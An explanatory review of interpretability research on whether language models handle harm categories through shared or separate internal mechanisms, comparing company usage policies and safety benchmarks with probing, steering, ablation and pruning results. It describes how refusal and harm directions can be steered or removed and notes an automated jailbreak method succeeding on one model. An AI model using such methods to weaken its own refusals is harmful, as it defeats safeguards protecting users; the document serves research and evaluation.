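# Do language models divide harm into the categories that content policies and safety benchmarks use?

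## What it means for a model to treat harms as one thing or as many

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can draft a fraudulent invoice as easily as an honest one. Their developers train them to refuse harmful requests, publish policies on what users may not do with them, and test each new model before release. Both the policies and the tests rely on a harm taxonomy, a written list that defines each kind of harm, or harm category, such as fraud or hate speech. Developers commonly test by category coverage, which means sending the model prompts from every category on the list and reporting a score for each category.

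OpenAI's system card (a safety report) for GPT-5.5 Instant reports scores of 0.957 for nonviolent illicit behaviour, 0.878 for self-harm and 0.827 for hate, where higher is better. These scores may or may not measure three separate abilities. Requests for a fake-invoice scheme, a post that mocks an ethnic group as subhuman, and a virus that deletes files have little subject matter in common, yet all three may set off largely the same response inside a model. In that case, the scores partly measure the same thing, and one fault could lower them all together. Otherwise, each score carries information that the others lack.

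One model's scores rarely show whether it treats harms as one thing or as many. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 reports that the model responded harmlessly to single harmful requests almost two percentage points less often than Claude Opus 5, and traces most of the gap to one policy area, illegal substances. A weakness specific to that area could explain the gap, but so could a general weakening, which would show first wherever the test prompts lay closest to the line between refusing and complying. In its tests of longer conversations, Anthropic grades each risk area by its own rubric and warns readers not to compare scores across categories, so a gap between two categories need not reflect anything in the model. Researchers have therefore turned to studying the computations inside models and analyzing the scores of many models together.

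### The tools for looking inside a model

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. An activation is the list of numbers, often several thousand long, that the model computes at one layer for one token. A direction is a vector in the space of activations that tracks some property, such as how harmful a request is.

The linear representation hypothesis holds that models store properties of text as directions. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, counted 447 new papers that used the phrase in 2025, against 11 in 2023. They also list exceptions, such as models that place the days of the week on a circle, and argue that a claim about a direction has a definite meaning only for a stated model, layer, dataset and definition of the property. In one case they describe, researchers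 tried to read the colour of each stone, black or white, from the activations of a small model trained on records of the board game Othello, and got 62–75% right. Accuracy rose to 99% when the researchers instead tried to read whether each stone belonged to the player to move or to the opponent. The model had stored the information under a different division from the one they first tried. A model could likewise divide harm clearly, but into categories that no policy uses.

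A toy example with activations of only two numbers shows how the main tools work. Suppose fraud requests average (5, 2) and harmless requests average (1, 2). The difference of means subtracts the second average from the first to get the fraud direction, (4, 0). Cosine similarity compares two directions by the angle between them, regardless of their lengths. It is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles, and −1 when they are opposite. The directions (4, 0) and (3, 3) are 45 degrees apart, so their cosine similarity is 0.71.

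A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on activations to test whether they carry some information. *Death by a Thousand Directions* (Shah, Angeline and colleagues, 2025) uses one probe for each of 55 kinds of harm. Each has the standard linear form σ(w·x + b), which multiplies the activation x by learned weights w, adds a constant b, and converts the sum into a probability with the function σ. With w = (1, 0) and b = −3, the average fraud request in the toy case gets 0.88 and the average harmless one 0.12. Separating requests this way shows little more than that the information is present. *Do vision models know that three is three?* (2026) points out that a probe can separate two classes even when no consistent direction changes one into the other.

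To find out whether the model uses the information, experimenters have to intervene on the model. Steering adds a direction to the model's activations. In the toy case, adding (4, 0) to a harmless request at (1, 2) moves it to (5, 2), where the fraud requests lie, and the experimenter checks whether the model now refuses. Ablation removes a direction or component. In the toy case, it sets the first number to zero, which moves fraud and harmless requests to (0, 2), so later layers receive the same values for both.

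Pruning sets chosen weights in a model to zero. Weights are the numbers that the model learns in training and applies to every input. A researcher might prune weights that matter for malware requests and then check whether the model can still produce hate speech. Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026) used pruning this way in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*. They note that if a behaviour disappears when weights are pruned, those weights were necessary for it. The weights were not sufficient, however, because a model that keeps only those weights stops working.

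### Recognising, refusing, producing and scoring

In arguments about language models, "shared across harms" can refer to how a model recognises harm, how it refuses, how it produces harmful text, or how scores vary across many models. Harms can be separate in one of these senses and shared in another, much as an office building can have separate detectors for smoke, heat and gas all wired to one bell. Cutting the wire to the bell silences every warning, while a blocked smoke detector leaves the gas warning intact. An inspector of a hundred such buildings may also find that the smoke, heat and gas scores rise and fall together simply because some owners pay for maintenance and others don't.

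Experiments can separate a model's recognition of harm from its refusal. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) showed models a harmless instruction and asked whether it could cause harm, with "Certainly" and "No" as the permitted answers. Steering along a harmfulness direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", but steering along the refusal direction, whose strength governs whether the model declines to answer, mostly left it at "No". *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) later found the two directions nearly at right angles in one model, GPT-OSS, with a cosine of 0.16. Zhao and colleagues' forum post about their paper adds that the refusal direction stays much the same across kinds of harm, whereas the harmfulness direction can differ, which would fit a model that represents kinds of harm separately but refuses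 them all through one mechanism.

A reader of the post objected that a model which answers "No" has answered the question rather than refused. The researchers accepted that their refusal direction may work shallowly, by drawing out the words that usually open a refusal. Models also refuse for reasons unrelated to harm. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) includes requests that leave out necessary information and requests that exceed the model's abilities. Two refusal directions can therefore differ because the reasons for refusing differ, and that difference isn't evidence that the model separates fraud from hate.

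Producing harmful text is distinct from recognising harm. The models that Orgad and colleagues pruned lost much of their ability to carry out harmful requests, but they could still recognise such requests and explain the dangers. Finding that models use the same weights to produce many kinds of harmful text therefore doesn't show whether they recognise those harms as one thing or as many.

The evidence from scores differs in that it comes from a population of models. Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, tested 61 configurations of models and found that a single factor dominated. A factor is an unobserved quantity that researchers infer from the way many scores rise and fall together. They concluded that models refuse different harms "mainly through a shared mechanism". But the same pattern would appear if some developers trained thoroughly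 on every category and others trained little on any of them, even if each model handled every harm separately. In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026), which covers 134 models, three factors fit better than one, though these factors group whole benchmarks and so do not separate fraud from hate, for example.

### Three hypotheses and what they predict

To recognize, refuse or produce harmful content, a model might use a separate mechanism for each harm category, one mechanism for all of them, or a shared core with category-specific parts. Three kinds of experiment provide evidence about which it uses. In probing, researchers test whether a probe for one category also works on another. In clustering, they group activations by how close they are to each other. Transfer experiments involve producing an effect with one category and checking whether it also appears in another.

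| Hypothesis | Probing | Clustering | Transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate mechanisms | A fraud probe does no better than chance on hate | Each category forms its own group, and no region is common to harmful requests | Changing the response to fraud leaves hate as it was |
| One mechanism | A fraud probe works as well on hate as on fraud | Harmful requests form one group, and any subgroups reflect topic alone | Changing the response to fraud changes every category about equally |
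| Shared core plus category-specific parts | A fraud probe beats chance on hate but does better on fraud | Categories form smaller groups within one harmful group | The change reaches every category, most strongly fraud and its close relatives |

A fraud probe that does well on fraud is consistent with every row of the table, so the informative tests are those that train a probe on one category and try it on another. Even these can mislead, because fraud and malware requests differ in topic as well as in the kind of harm, and a probe or a clustering method may pick up the vocabulary of banking and computing. Park, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Fine-grained Harm Signals in LLM Safety*, addressed this by pairing each harmful prompt with a harmless one on nearly the same subject. In one pair, both prompts ask for a plan for a hidden indoor growing operation, one for illegal cannabis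 and the other for heirloom tomatoes. Subtracting one prompt's activations from the other's removes most of what relates to gardening. But the researchers kept only the pairs in which the model refused the harmful prompt and answered the harmless one, so harm and refusal still vary together. They took the activations from the end of the user's request, where Zhao and colleagues had located harmfulness, which reduces the risk of confusing harm with refusal but doesn't rule it out.

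The common hierarchical clustering method, which merges the nearest items step by step, produces nested groups from any data, so a nested diagram is evidence for the third hypothesis only if the groups are tighter than chance would make them. Strong transfer may come from damage to a late step that all categories pass through, or from damage to the whole model. Orgad and colleagues checked for damage to the whole model by running their pruned models on ordinary tests of knowledge, mathematics and programming.

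The third hypothesis also has an unfair advantage: nearly every result short of the two extremes fits it. It becomes testable when researchers measure how large the shared part is and what each part does. Park and colleagues do this by first computing a general harm direction, the difference between harmful and harmless requests with all categories pooled. They then take one category's harm direction and subtract its overlap with the general one. What is left is the category residual:

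residual = v − (v · g)g,

where v is the category's direction and g is the general harm direction scaled to length 1. If one mechanism did all the work, steering along a residual should not make harmless requests look harmful to the model. In their experiments some residuals did so and others had almost no effect.

### Why a cosine of 0.5 settles little

Many studies report how similar two category directions are as a cosine, and the figure often falls somewhere in the middle. Suppose that the fraud direction and the malware direction share a part of length 1, that each also has a part of its own of length 1, and that these parts all stand at right angles. With one coordinate for each part, fraud is (1, 1, 0) and malware is (1, 0, 1). Multiplying entry by entry and adding up gives 1. Each direction has length √2. The cosine is therefore

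1 / (√2 × √2) = 0.5.

A researcher could correctly call these directions either distinct, since they are 60 degrees apart, or shared, since half of each one's squared length lies in the common part. A cosine of 0.5 fits the third hypothesis and is compatible with both words in their ordinary sense. In general, if the shared part has length a and each separate part has length b, the cosine is a²/(a² + b²). The shared part is therefore three times as long as the separate part at a cosine of 0.9, and still a third as long at 0.1.

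Two categories' directions can also have a cosine of 0.5 when the categories share no harm at all. A difference of means runs from the average harmless activation to the average harmful one, so categories that use the same harmless prompts have directions that start from the same point. If the fraud, malware and harmless averages are all equally far from each other, they form an equilateral triangle, and the 60-degree angle between the two directions gives a cosine of 0.5. This makes it harder to interpret the typical cosines of 0.4 to 0.6 that Joad and colleagues report between refusal directions, because they used one pool of harmless prompts for ten of their eleven sets. However, their directions also cluster by the reason for refusing, which a common starting point would not produce by itself. Park and colleagues' design avoids the problem by using separate matched prompts for each category.

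A moderate cosine between two harm directions is unlikely to be due to chance, because two random vectors in a space of 4,096 dimensions almost always have a cosine within 0.05 of zero. For the same reason, a cosine near zero is weak evidence of a meaningful separation, as Lee and colleagues note of earlier work that emphasized right angles between concepts. *How Relations Impose Embedding-Space Structure* (2026) cites findings that models represent independent features almost at right angles, while correlated features overlap. Fraud and malware might therefore share a direction partly because they appear together in training text, even if a model doesn't treat them alike.

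A cosine also describes only one layer. *Analysing Self-Harm Representations in Language Models* (2026) found that the direction for self-harm rotates substantially between early and late layers. Park and colleagues steered along category residuals, which are at right angles to the general harm direction at the layer of the intervention. This usually moved activations at later layers towards the general harm direction, and by more than steering along random right-angled directions did. Two parts with a cosine of exactly 0 at one layer can therefore still contribute to the same response at later layers.

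## How policies and benchmarks divide harm

Park and colleagues took their 11 harm categories from CatQA, a set of harmful questions sorted into categories from the usage policies of OpenAI and Meta. Researchers who look for these categories in a model's activations are therefore comparing the model with rules that two companies wrote for their customers. Some of those rules distinguish one kind of harm from another, but others single out conduct that could expose the company to a lawsuit or scandal, and there is less reason to expect a model to represent that distinction.

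### Seven lists side by side

Klyman (2024), in *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models*, collected the policies of 30 developers and found 127 distinct prohibited uses. Anthropic's policy listed 69, and the policy of the Technology Innovation Institute, which makes the Falcon models, listed six. Misinformation and harassment each appeared in 26 policies, harm to children in 21, political content in nine and weapons in seven. A use that a policy doesn't list may still be prohibited, because all 30 developers also ban unlawful content in general terms.

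OpenAI and Anthropic have both rewritten their policies since. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) took effect on November 20, 2026 and has five headings: protecting people, respecting privacy, keeping young people safe, empowering people, and training other models. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* has 15 headings for uses it prohibits outright and a separate part for high-risk uses it allows under certain conditions. ConductAtlas, a service that tracks such documents, dates Anthropic's policy to November 12, 2026 on its page *Anthropic API usage policy*.

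Benchmark makers need prompts as well as category definitions. *Safety Beyond the Interface* (Khatri, Prabhu and Neogi, 2026) describes BeaverTails, from 2023, as having about 364,000 question-and-answer pairs with labels for 14 harm categories. *Towards Inference-time Category-wise Safety Steering for Large Language Models* (2024) reports that it also has a "safe" label. *Language Models are Homer Simpson!* (Bhardwaj, Do and Poria, 2024) introduced CatQA, which has 11 categories, each with five subcategories of ten questions.

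*AIR-Bench 2024* (Zeng, Yang and colleagues, 2024) divides harm much more finely, with 5,694 prompts for the 314 narrowest categories of a four-level taxonomy. *AI Risk Categorization Decoded (AIR 2024)* (2024) sets out that taxonomy, which combines company policies with rules from the European Union, the United States and China. *The Bitter Lesson of Misuse Detection* (Mariaccia, Segerie and Dorn, 2025) presents BELLS, which tests systems that screen prompts. Its 11 categories draw on the EU's AI Act and OpenAI's policy. *HarmProfile* (Ma, Wu and colleagues, 2026) merges the policies of OpenAI and Anthropic with public standards, including AILuminate, a benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons.

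| Taxonomy | Date | Categories | What it sorts | Main principles of division |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI usage policies | November 2026 | 5 headings | Conduct of users | The interest at stake, such as safety or privacy |
| Anthropic usage policy | November 2026 | 15 headings of prohibitions | Conduct of users | Topic, with separate headings for law, children and the company's platform |
| BeaverTails | 2023 | 14, plus "safe" | Questions with their answers | Topic |
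| CatQA | February 2024 | 11, with 55 subcategories | Questions | A mixture of topic, law, victim, effect and licensing rules |
| AIR-Bench 2024 | July 2024 | 4, 16, 45 and 314 at successive levels | Requests | Risks that regulators and companies name |
| BELLS | July 2025 | 11 | Prompts | Topic, with severity graded separately |
| HarmProfile | 2026 | 15, with 57 subcategories | Texts that models produced | Topic, with one category for attacks on models |

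Two lists with the same number of categories can divide harm differently. Anthropic's policy and HarmProfile both have 15, but HarmProfile gives self-harm and intellectual property their own categories, while Anthropic's policy covers each in a single line under a broader heading. Anthropic's policy in turn has separate headings for disinformation, deceptive campaigns and interference with elections. Benchmarks in current use also differ in how many categories they have. *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues, 2026) includes one with five harm areas and another, AIR-Bench, with 314.

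Finer lists can show differences that an average hides. Zeng and colleagues found that models tested on AIR-Bench mostly refused to write hate speech about age, while many rarely refused when it was about genetic information or occupation. But finer lists leave fewer prompts for each category. AIR-Bench has about 18 for each of its narrowest categories, while CatQA has 50 for each main category. If a model refuses 80% of requests of some kind, its score on 18 independent prompts has a standard error of about nine percentage points. Some AIR-Bench prompts reword others, in dialect or with an appeal to authority, so they give less information than 18 unrelated prompts would.

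### What decides where a line falls

Most categories name a topic, such as malware or hate speech, but some are defined in other ways. CatQA's child abuse category depends on who the victim is, as does OpenAI's heading on young people, which bars exposing minors to graphic violence that adults may see. CatQA's "illegal activity" depends on the law, as does Anthropic's opening heading, which ends with a ban on violating any other law in the user's jurisdiction, so what these categories cover varies from place to place. Baidu and DeepSeek forbid content that subverts state power, in wording that Klyman traces to Chinese government requirements, and "state subversion" is now one of HarmProfile's 57 subcategories.

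The user's purpose and circumstances can matter more than the text of a request. Anthropic permits searching for vulnerabilities in a computer system only with the owner's authorisation. A security consultant and an attacker could type the same request, so a benchmark prompt that omits the circumstances cannot distinguish between them.

Severity affects these categories less than one might expect. BELLS separates chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from other physical harm, whereas HarmProfile groups them with illegal firearms. Qi and colleagues (2023) acknowledged in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* that they judged whether content was inappropriate without considering how much harm it could do. An unweighted average over such categories gives a failure on spam the same weight as a failure on nerve agents.

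Some prohibitions in content policies protect the developer. Of the 30 developers in Klyman's study, 22 prohibited using their models' outputs to train other models or to build competing services. OpenAI now puts training rival models under a separate heading, though it gives a safety reason, which is that a model trained on another's outputs can gain the other's capabilities without its safeguards. Klyman suggests that liability explains why over 40 of the 127 prohibited uses concern potentially illegal content. He also notes that more policies mention misinformation than child sexual abuse material, and takes this as a sign that some developers respond more to political and reputational risk than to the amount of harm.

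Under both OpenAI's and Anthropic's policies, whether professional advice breaks a rule depends on facts outside the conversation. OpenAI forbids building or offering tools that give others tailored advice requiring a licence, unless a licensed professional is appropriately involved. Anthropic permits legal, medical and financial advice to individuals if a qualified person reviews it and the recipient knows AI produced it. When professional advice becomes a test category, a question about a pension can contain no sign of malice, and a model that answers it has not necessarily helped anyone break a rule.

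Models' behaviour fits this reading. For the BELLS benchmark, Mariaccia and colleagues asked six general-purpose models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, to classify prompts as harmful or benign. All six flagged every prompt about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but they flagged only 3% to 30% of the prompts that the benchmark counts as harmful requests for expert advice. Each category had only about 30 prompts, so the percentages are imprecise, but the gap is far too large to be noise. Refusals follow a similar pattern in AIR-Bench, where the 22 models that Zeng and colleagues tested refused least often on advice in regulated industries, automated decisions and political persuasion. Developers may have trained these models less thoroughly on such requests. But the BELLS result concerns the models' judgement of harm as well as their willingness to answer, so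 at least part of the gap comes from a difference between what the models judge harmful and what the list counts as harm.

### From policy text to test questions

In 2023, Qi and colleagues compared OpenAI's prohibited uses with those of Meta's Llama 2 and made a benchmark, later known as HEx-PHI, of 11 categories with 30 prompts each. Two of the categories, economic harm and political campaigning, had no counterpart in Meta's policy. The researchers left out three of OpenAI's prohibitions, on legal advice, medical diagnosis and treatment, and high-risk government decisions, after GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 answered most of the examples they tried. They kept financial advice, although Meta's policy covered it in the same line as legal and medical advice.

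If benchmark makers drop the prohibitions that models don't follow, the remaining categories are ones that models tend to refuse, and refusal will look more uniform across the benchmark than it is across the policy. A researcher could then find a common refusal mechanism in every category tested, partly because the benchmark excluded the exceptions.

Bhardwaj and colleagues adopted the 11 categories for CatQA in 2024 and used a language model with no safety training to help write subcategories and questions. Some categories changed meaning. OpenAI had given gambling and multi-level marketing as examples of economic harm, but CatQA's subcategories of economic harm are financial fraud, intellectual-property theft, market manipulation, employment scams and investment scams.

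"Tailored financial advice" changed in a different way. OpenAI's rule covered advice that no qualified person had reviewed. Several of CatQA's subcategories, such as retirement planning and debt management, sound harmless, but the sample questions are about how to exploit tax loopholes or manipulate a credit report. These questions add a bad intention that the rule did not require. The questions on political campaigning do the same. OpenAI barred the activity itself, while the sample questions are about deepfaked advertisements and fake grassroots movements.

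Park and colleagues wrote matched pairs of harmful and harmless prompts in 2026. Their harmful prompt for political campaigning asks for an advertisement that impersonates a candidate, and its harmless partner asks for one that presents a candidate's positions accurately. OpenAI bars both because its policy still prohibits political campaigning. Anthropic bars only the impersonation, having replaced its blanket ban on political content with limits on deceptive or disruptive uses, as Neowin's *Anthropic updates policy to tackle new agentic AI risks* reported. Because both prompts involve campaigning, the activation difference between them should reflect deception and cannot show whether a model treats campaigning itself as a harm. The example for financial advice involves no deception. The user wants to put all of their savings into one meme stock and is the likely victim.

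Policies can change after benchmarks are built from them. CatQA draws on the policies of two companies, and took its "adult content" category from OpenAI's 2023 policy, which restricted adult content and dating apps. OpenAI's current policy prohibits sexual violence, non-consensual intimate content and any sexualisation of minors, but has no general entry for adult content. Experiments on CatQA in 2026 therefore include a category that OpenAI no longer lists. Anthropic still bans sexually explicit material outright.

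Khan and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments*, compare five popular benchmarks, including HEx-PHI, that, like CatQA, derive their categories from major providers' usage policies. Benchmarks with this common origin do not necessarily agree about a category.

Zeng and colleagues built AIR-Bench because they thought existing safety benchmarks covered too little of what governments and companies regulate. Their taxonomy, AIR 2024, has 45 categories at its third level. They found 23 of these in HEx-PHI, 12 in HarmBench and 32 in SALAD-Bench, which combines eight earlier benchmarks. None of the three covered automated decision-making, despite its prominence in regulation. These figures measure coverage of existing rules, so omitting a harm that no regulator or company has yet named would not lower them. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026)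 criticizes AIR 2024 on similar grounds, noting that its developers accept that the categories need periodic updates but do not specify what risks might arise outside institutional frameworks.

### Requests that fit two categories

When a list divides harm by several principles, its categories overlap. Malware is a means and loss of privacy is an effect, so a request for malware that steals personal data involves both. In CatQA, it could go under spyware, a subcategory of malware, or data theft, a subcategory of privacy violation. Weapons are listed under illegal activity, and weapon making under physical harm. The sample question for financial fraud, which is under economic harm, is about synthetic identity theft, but identity theft is listed under fraud. One sample question under adult content is about sexual dialogue with minors, which the child-abuse category also covers.

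These overlaps cause few problems in a usage policy. Anthropic lists malware under both computer systems and fraud, and it mentions impersonation in connection with children, disinformation, deceptive campaigns and elections. A moderator needs only one broken rule to suspend an account, and repeating a harm under several headings makes it less likely that a case will be covered by none of them.

In an experiment, overlap can imitate a shared mechanism. Park and colleagues drew 20 prompt pairs from each of a category's five subcategories, so the category's harm direction is the average of five subcategory directions. Suppose that a model represents every subcategory separately, with directions of equal length at right angles to each other, and that two categories have one subcategory in common, as illegal activity and physical harm have weapons. Adding up five unit vectors gives each category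 a squared length of 5, and the common subcategory contributes 1 to the product of the two sums. The cosine similarity is

1 / (√5 × √5) = 0.2.

With three subcategories in common, the cosine would be 0.6. Economic harm and fraud in CatQA may come close to that overlap, since financial fraud, employment scams and investment scams are all kinds of fraud. Real subcategory directions are unlikely to be at right angles, so these figures do not estimate any model's cosines. But they show that two categories can have similar directions because the list includes similar requests under both names.

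Scores can cause the same confusion. A model that answers every weapons question and refuses everything else would score 80% on both illegal activity and physical harm. It would seem to have a general weakness across both categories, although it fails only on weapons questions.

For later lists, Zeng and colleagues tried to minimise overlap when they wrote their prompts, and Ma and colleagues merged near-duplicate categories from their sources, but some overlap remains. HarmProfile puts illegal firearms under weapons but arms trafficking under illicit activity, and spyware under cyber offence but surveillance and stalking under privacy. Its last category, attacks on models, includes jailbreaks and prompt injection, which can be used to obtain harmful content in any of the other 14 categories.

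### Categories in system cards

System cards divide harm in yet another way. OpenAI's card for GPT-5.5 Instant has a separate score for hate, but the company's current usage policy mentions hate only as a motive for violence, and lists harassment and defamation elsewhere. The card's label "nonviolent illicit behaviour" groups acts by whether they are illegal and nonviolent, so it could cover anything from tax fraud to drug dealing.

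Klyman distinguishes usage policies, which govern what customers may do, from model behaviour policies, which govern what the model should do and are usually broader. This distinction helps to explain the mismatch. Category scores in a system card measure how often the model responded as its developer wanted to prompts under a given label, so they cannot show how often customers break the corresponding rule.

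The level of detail can also differ. Most of Claude Fable 5.1's decline was in the area of illegal substances, which Anthropic's usage policy covers in one line under its heading on illegal activity. The same heading includes human trafficking and intellectual property. A single score for the whole heading would have shown a smaller drop and made its cause harder to find.

### Why companies keep separate categories

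Developers would have practical reasons to separate harms into categories even if a model handled every harm through one mechanism. Anthropic enforces its rules with measures ranging from a warning to terminating an account, and a user who wants to contest a measure needs to know which rule it was based on. Categories also let developers limit exceptions to one kind of work. Anthropic runs separate verification programmes for cybersecurity and the life sciences, so that a penetration tester can apply for looser safeguards on software exploits without also getting them on pathogens.

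Companies also have legal and reporting duties that apply to particular harms. OpenAI reports apparent child sexual abuse material, but not spam, to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children in the United States. Chinese guidance from February 2024 lists 31 safety risks that providers must prohibit, according to Klyman, so a company operating in China needs a list at least that detailed.

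Evaluators can also use categories to divide the work of judging answers. Qi and colleagues expected that assessing how realistic and serious a harmful answer is would take expertise from many domains, and a malware specialist is seldom the right person to assess advice on eating disorders. Automated graders may also benefit from specialisation. Zeng and colleagues gave their grading model a separate set of instructions for each category. Its agreement with human graders, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 for chance agreement, 1 for perfect agreement), was 0.86, compared with 0.69 in earlier work that used one set of instructions for all categories. The two figures come from different prompts and answers, so the instructions may account for only part of the difference.

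Finally, policy categories can influence how models are trained. Klyman cites OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4, which describes filtering some policy-violating material, such as erotic content, out of the training data and training the model to refuse requests for illicit advice. The risks Meta says it wanted to reduce when training Llama 2 closely match the model's usage policy. If developers collect training examples category by category, a model may learn to separate fraud from hate partly because the policy lists them separately. A match between a model's activations and a harm taxonomy could therefore reflect differences that are present in ordinary text, or it could result from training based on the taxonomy.

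## Probing for separate kinds of harm in a model's activations

Two research groups have used CatQA to test whether a model's activations separate the kinds of harm that usage policies list. Shah and colleagues found in 2025 that the directions for 55 kinds of harm lie almost on a single line. Park and colleagues found in 2026 that some categories keep a separate harm signal even after the part they have in common is removed. The two findings are compatible, since a small category-specific part can still affect what a model does. How much either finding reveals about harm depends largely on which harmless prompts the researchers used for comparison.

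### Fifty-five probes and one direction

Shah and colleagues worked mainly with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta. They trained each of their 55 probes on ten harmful questions from one CatQA subcategory, such as racial hate, employment scams or weapons. The harmless examples came from Alpaca, a collection of everyday instructions that Stanford researchers released in 2023. The probes had a mean accuracy of about 0.90, and no subcategory was much easier or harder to detect than the others.

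Shah and colleagues treated the probes' weight vectors as 55 harm directions, put them into a matrix and computed its singular values, σ₁ to σ₅₅, in descending order. Each singular value measures how far the vectors as a group extend along one of a set of axes at right angles to each other. The effective rank is the number of axes needed to account for a chosen share η of the total:

effective rank(η) = the smallest k for which (σ₁² + … + σₖ²) / (σ₁² + … + σ₅₅²) ≥ η.

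The effective rank at η = 0.95 would be 53 if the 55 vectors were equally long and all at right angles to each other. Shah and colleagues found that it was 1 at every layer except one. Taken at face value, this means the model has a single direction for harm, and the 55 subcategories are minor variations on it.

The small differences between the vectors did not follow the policy categories either. Shah and colleagues grouped the vectors with k-means, a clustering method that assigns each vector to the group with the nearest average, and compared the groups with CatQA's 11 main categories. The adjusted Rand index, which is 1 for identical groupings and about 0 for chance agreement, averaged 0.0003 across layers and never exceeded 0.072. Two subcategories of hate were therefore no more likely to be grouped together than a subcategory of hate and one of malware. This is weak evidence against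 the categories because nearly all of the vectors' length lies along the common axis, and ten questions per probe are too few to estimate the rest well.

Other results from the same experiments are harder to reconcile with a single direction for harm. The probes' mean accuracy fell from 0.90 to 0.65 on data from other sources. Shah and colleagues also removed the dominant direction from the activations and trained 55 new probes on what was left. The new probes still reached a mean accuracy of 0.87, so the remaining activations evidently held plenty of information that separated CatQA from Alpaca. Some of that information may have had little to do with harm, since the words that most strongly triggered the new probe for racial hate at one layer included "thriller", "film" and "hardware".

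In *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams*, Llorente-Saguer (2026) ran a similar test on four small models and got a different result. The test measured AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen harmful prompt scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A single direction for harm in general scored at least 0.97. After Llorente-Saguer removed that direction, a newly fitted one averaged only 0.60 using the highest value of each activation dimension across the prompt's tokens, and 0.78 using the last token's activations alone.

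The two studies may differ because each of Shah and colleagues' new probes targeted only one subcategory. Such a probe could still use words about weapons or taxes after the common direction was removed, whereas a direction for harm in general cannot rely on any one topic. The models also differed in size, with eight billion parameters in one study and about one billion in the other. Even within one layer of one model, the direction depends on the method. Llorente-Saguer's two ways of reading activations gave harm directions about 73 degrees apart, and removing one barely reduced detection with the other.

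Interventions gave mixed evidence about whether models use the directions that Shah and colleagues found. Steering along the dominant direction nearly eliminated harmful answers from Llama, with little loss of general ability. But in a Qwen model of similar size, AutoDAN, an automated method of writing jailbreaks, succeeded every time with or without steering.

Ablating the whole space spanned by the 55 directions had little effect on how safely the models answered. In one version of the experiment, Llama's share of safe answers on JailbreakBench, a set of 100 harmful requests, rose from 89% to 94%, and Qwen's rose from 92% to 94%. If the models relied on these directions to recognise and refuse harmful requests, their answers should have become less safe. The models may have used information that the probes missed, or the probes may have found a difference between datasets that doesn't affect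 the models' responses.

### A common part that need not be harm

All 55 probes used harmless examples from Alpaca and harmful ones from CatQA. Bhardwaj and colleagues wrote all of CatQA's questions with the help of one language model. Each probe could therefore detect the style of a CatQA question as well as its kind of harm, and that style would be the same for all 55.

A constructed example, which is not a calculation from Shah and colleagues' paper, shows how much this could affect the effective rank. Suppose that each weight vector is the sum of a common part of length 5 and a part of its own of length 1, and that all these parts are at right angles. Each vector has a squared length of 25 + 1 = 26, so the total for 55 vectors is 1430. The largest squared singular value is 55 × 25 + 1 = 1376, where the final 1 comes from a slight tilt of the main axis towards the separate parts. The first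 axis therefore accounts for

1376 / 1430 = 0.96

of the total. The effective rank at 95% is 1, although the example contains 55 distinct parts by construction. Subtracting the average of the 55 vectors before the calculation would remove the common part, and the effective rank would jump from 1 to 52.

The calculation gives the same result whether the common part is harm or the difference between two datasets. One test would be to train 55 more probes to distinguish the same Alpaca prompts from harmless questions, written by the same language model about subjects such as cooking and gardening. If the effective rank of these probes were also 1, the original result would not be evidence of a common direction for harm.

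A trivial difference between datasets can separate them almost perfectly. All the instructions in AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful instructions, end with a full stop, while almost none of those in Alpaca do. Llorente-Saguer distinguished the two datasets by final punctuation alone, with an AUROC above 0.99.

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, tested for this problem directly in three models, including the one Shah and colleagues had studied. They trained probes to distinguish harmful prompts from prompts in the Alpaca dataset, then had GPT-4o replace the harmful words with harmless ones while keeping the sentence structure, so a question about making a bomb became one about making bread. In Llama, the probe's accuracy was 99.5% on the original AdvBench data and 20.6% on the rewrites, so it flagged about four in five harmless prompts as harmful. When GPT-4o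 then rephrased the same harmless content, accuracy rose to 96%.

A classifier that only counted words and short phrases was more than 95% accurate on most pairs of datasets. Probes on Llama's first layer, where the model has done very little processing, reached 97.9%. Both results suggest that the usual datasets are easy to separate without any representation of harm.

But a probe can fail on prompts that the model itself would classify correctly. When Wang and colleagues asked Llama whether prompts were safe, it classified at least 99.5% correctly in each of four datasets. They did not report its answers on the rewrites, where the comparison would have been most useful. Still, if sentence structure is enough to separate harmful prompts from Alpaca's, a probe trained with only Alpaca for contrast does not need to use the model's information about harm.

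Other results suggest that probes can find more than a dataset's style. Llorente-Saguer removed final punctuation and fitted a direction on AdvBench and Alpaca in each of 12 models. These directions separated harmful HarmBench prompts from XSTest's harmless prompts, which superficially resemble dangerous ones, with an average AUROC of 0.979. In *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (2026), probes scored at least 0.999 on 202 pairs of harmful and harmless requests with identical word counts, which rules out length as the explanation but not style or topic.

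Wang and colleagues had found much worse transfer. Their Llama probes, trained on two other harmful datasets, classified only 42% and 15% of AdvBench's prompts as harmful. The results may disagree partly because the measures differ. If every score drops on a new dataset, accuracy on harmful prompts can fall sharply because it depends on a threshold fixed during training, while AUROC can stay high because it depends only on the order of the scores.

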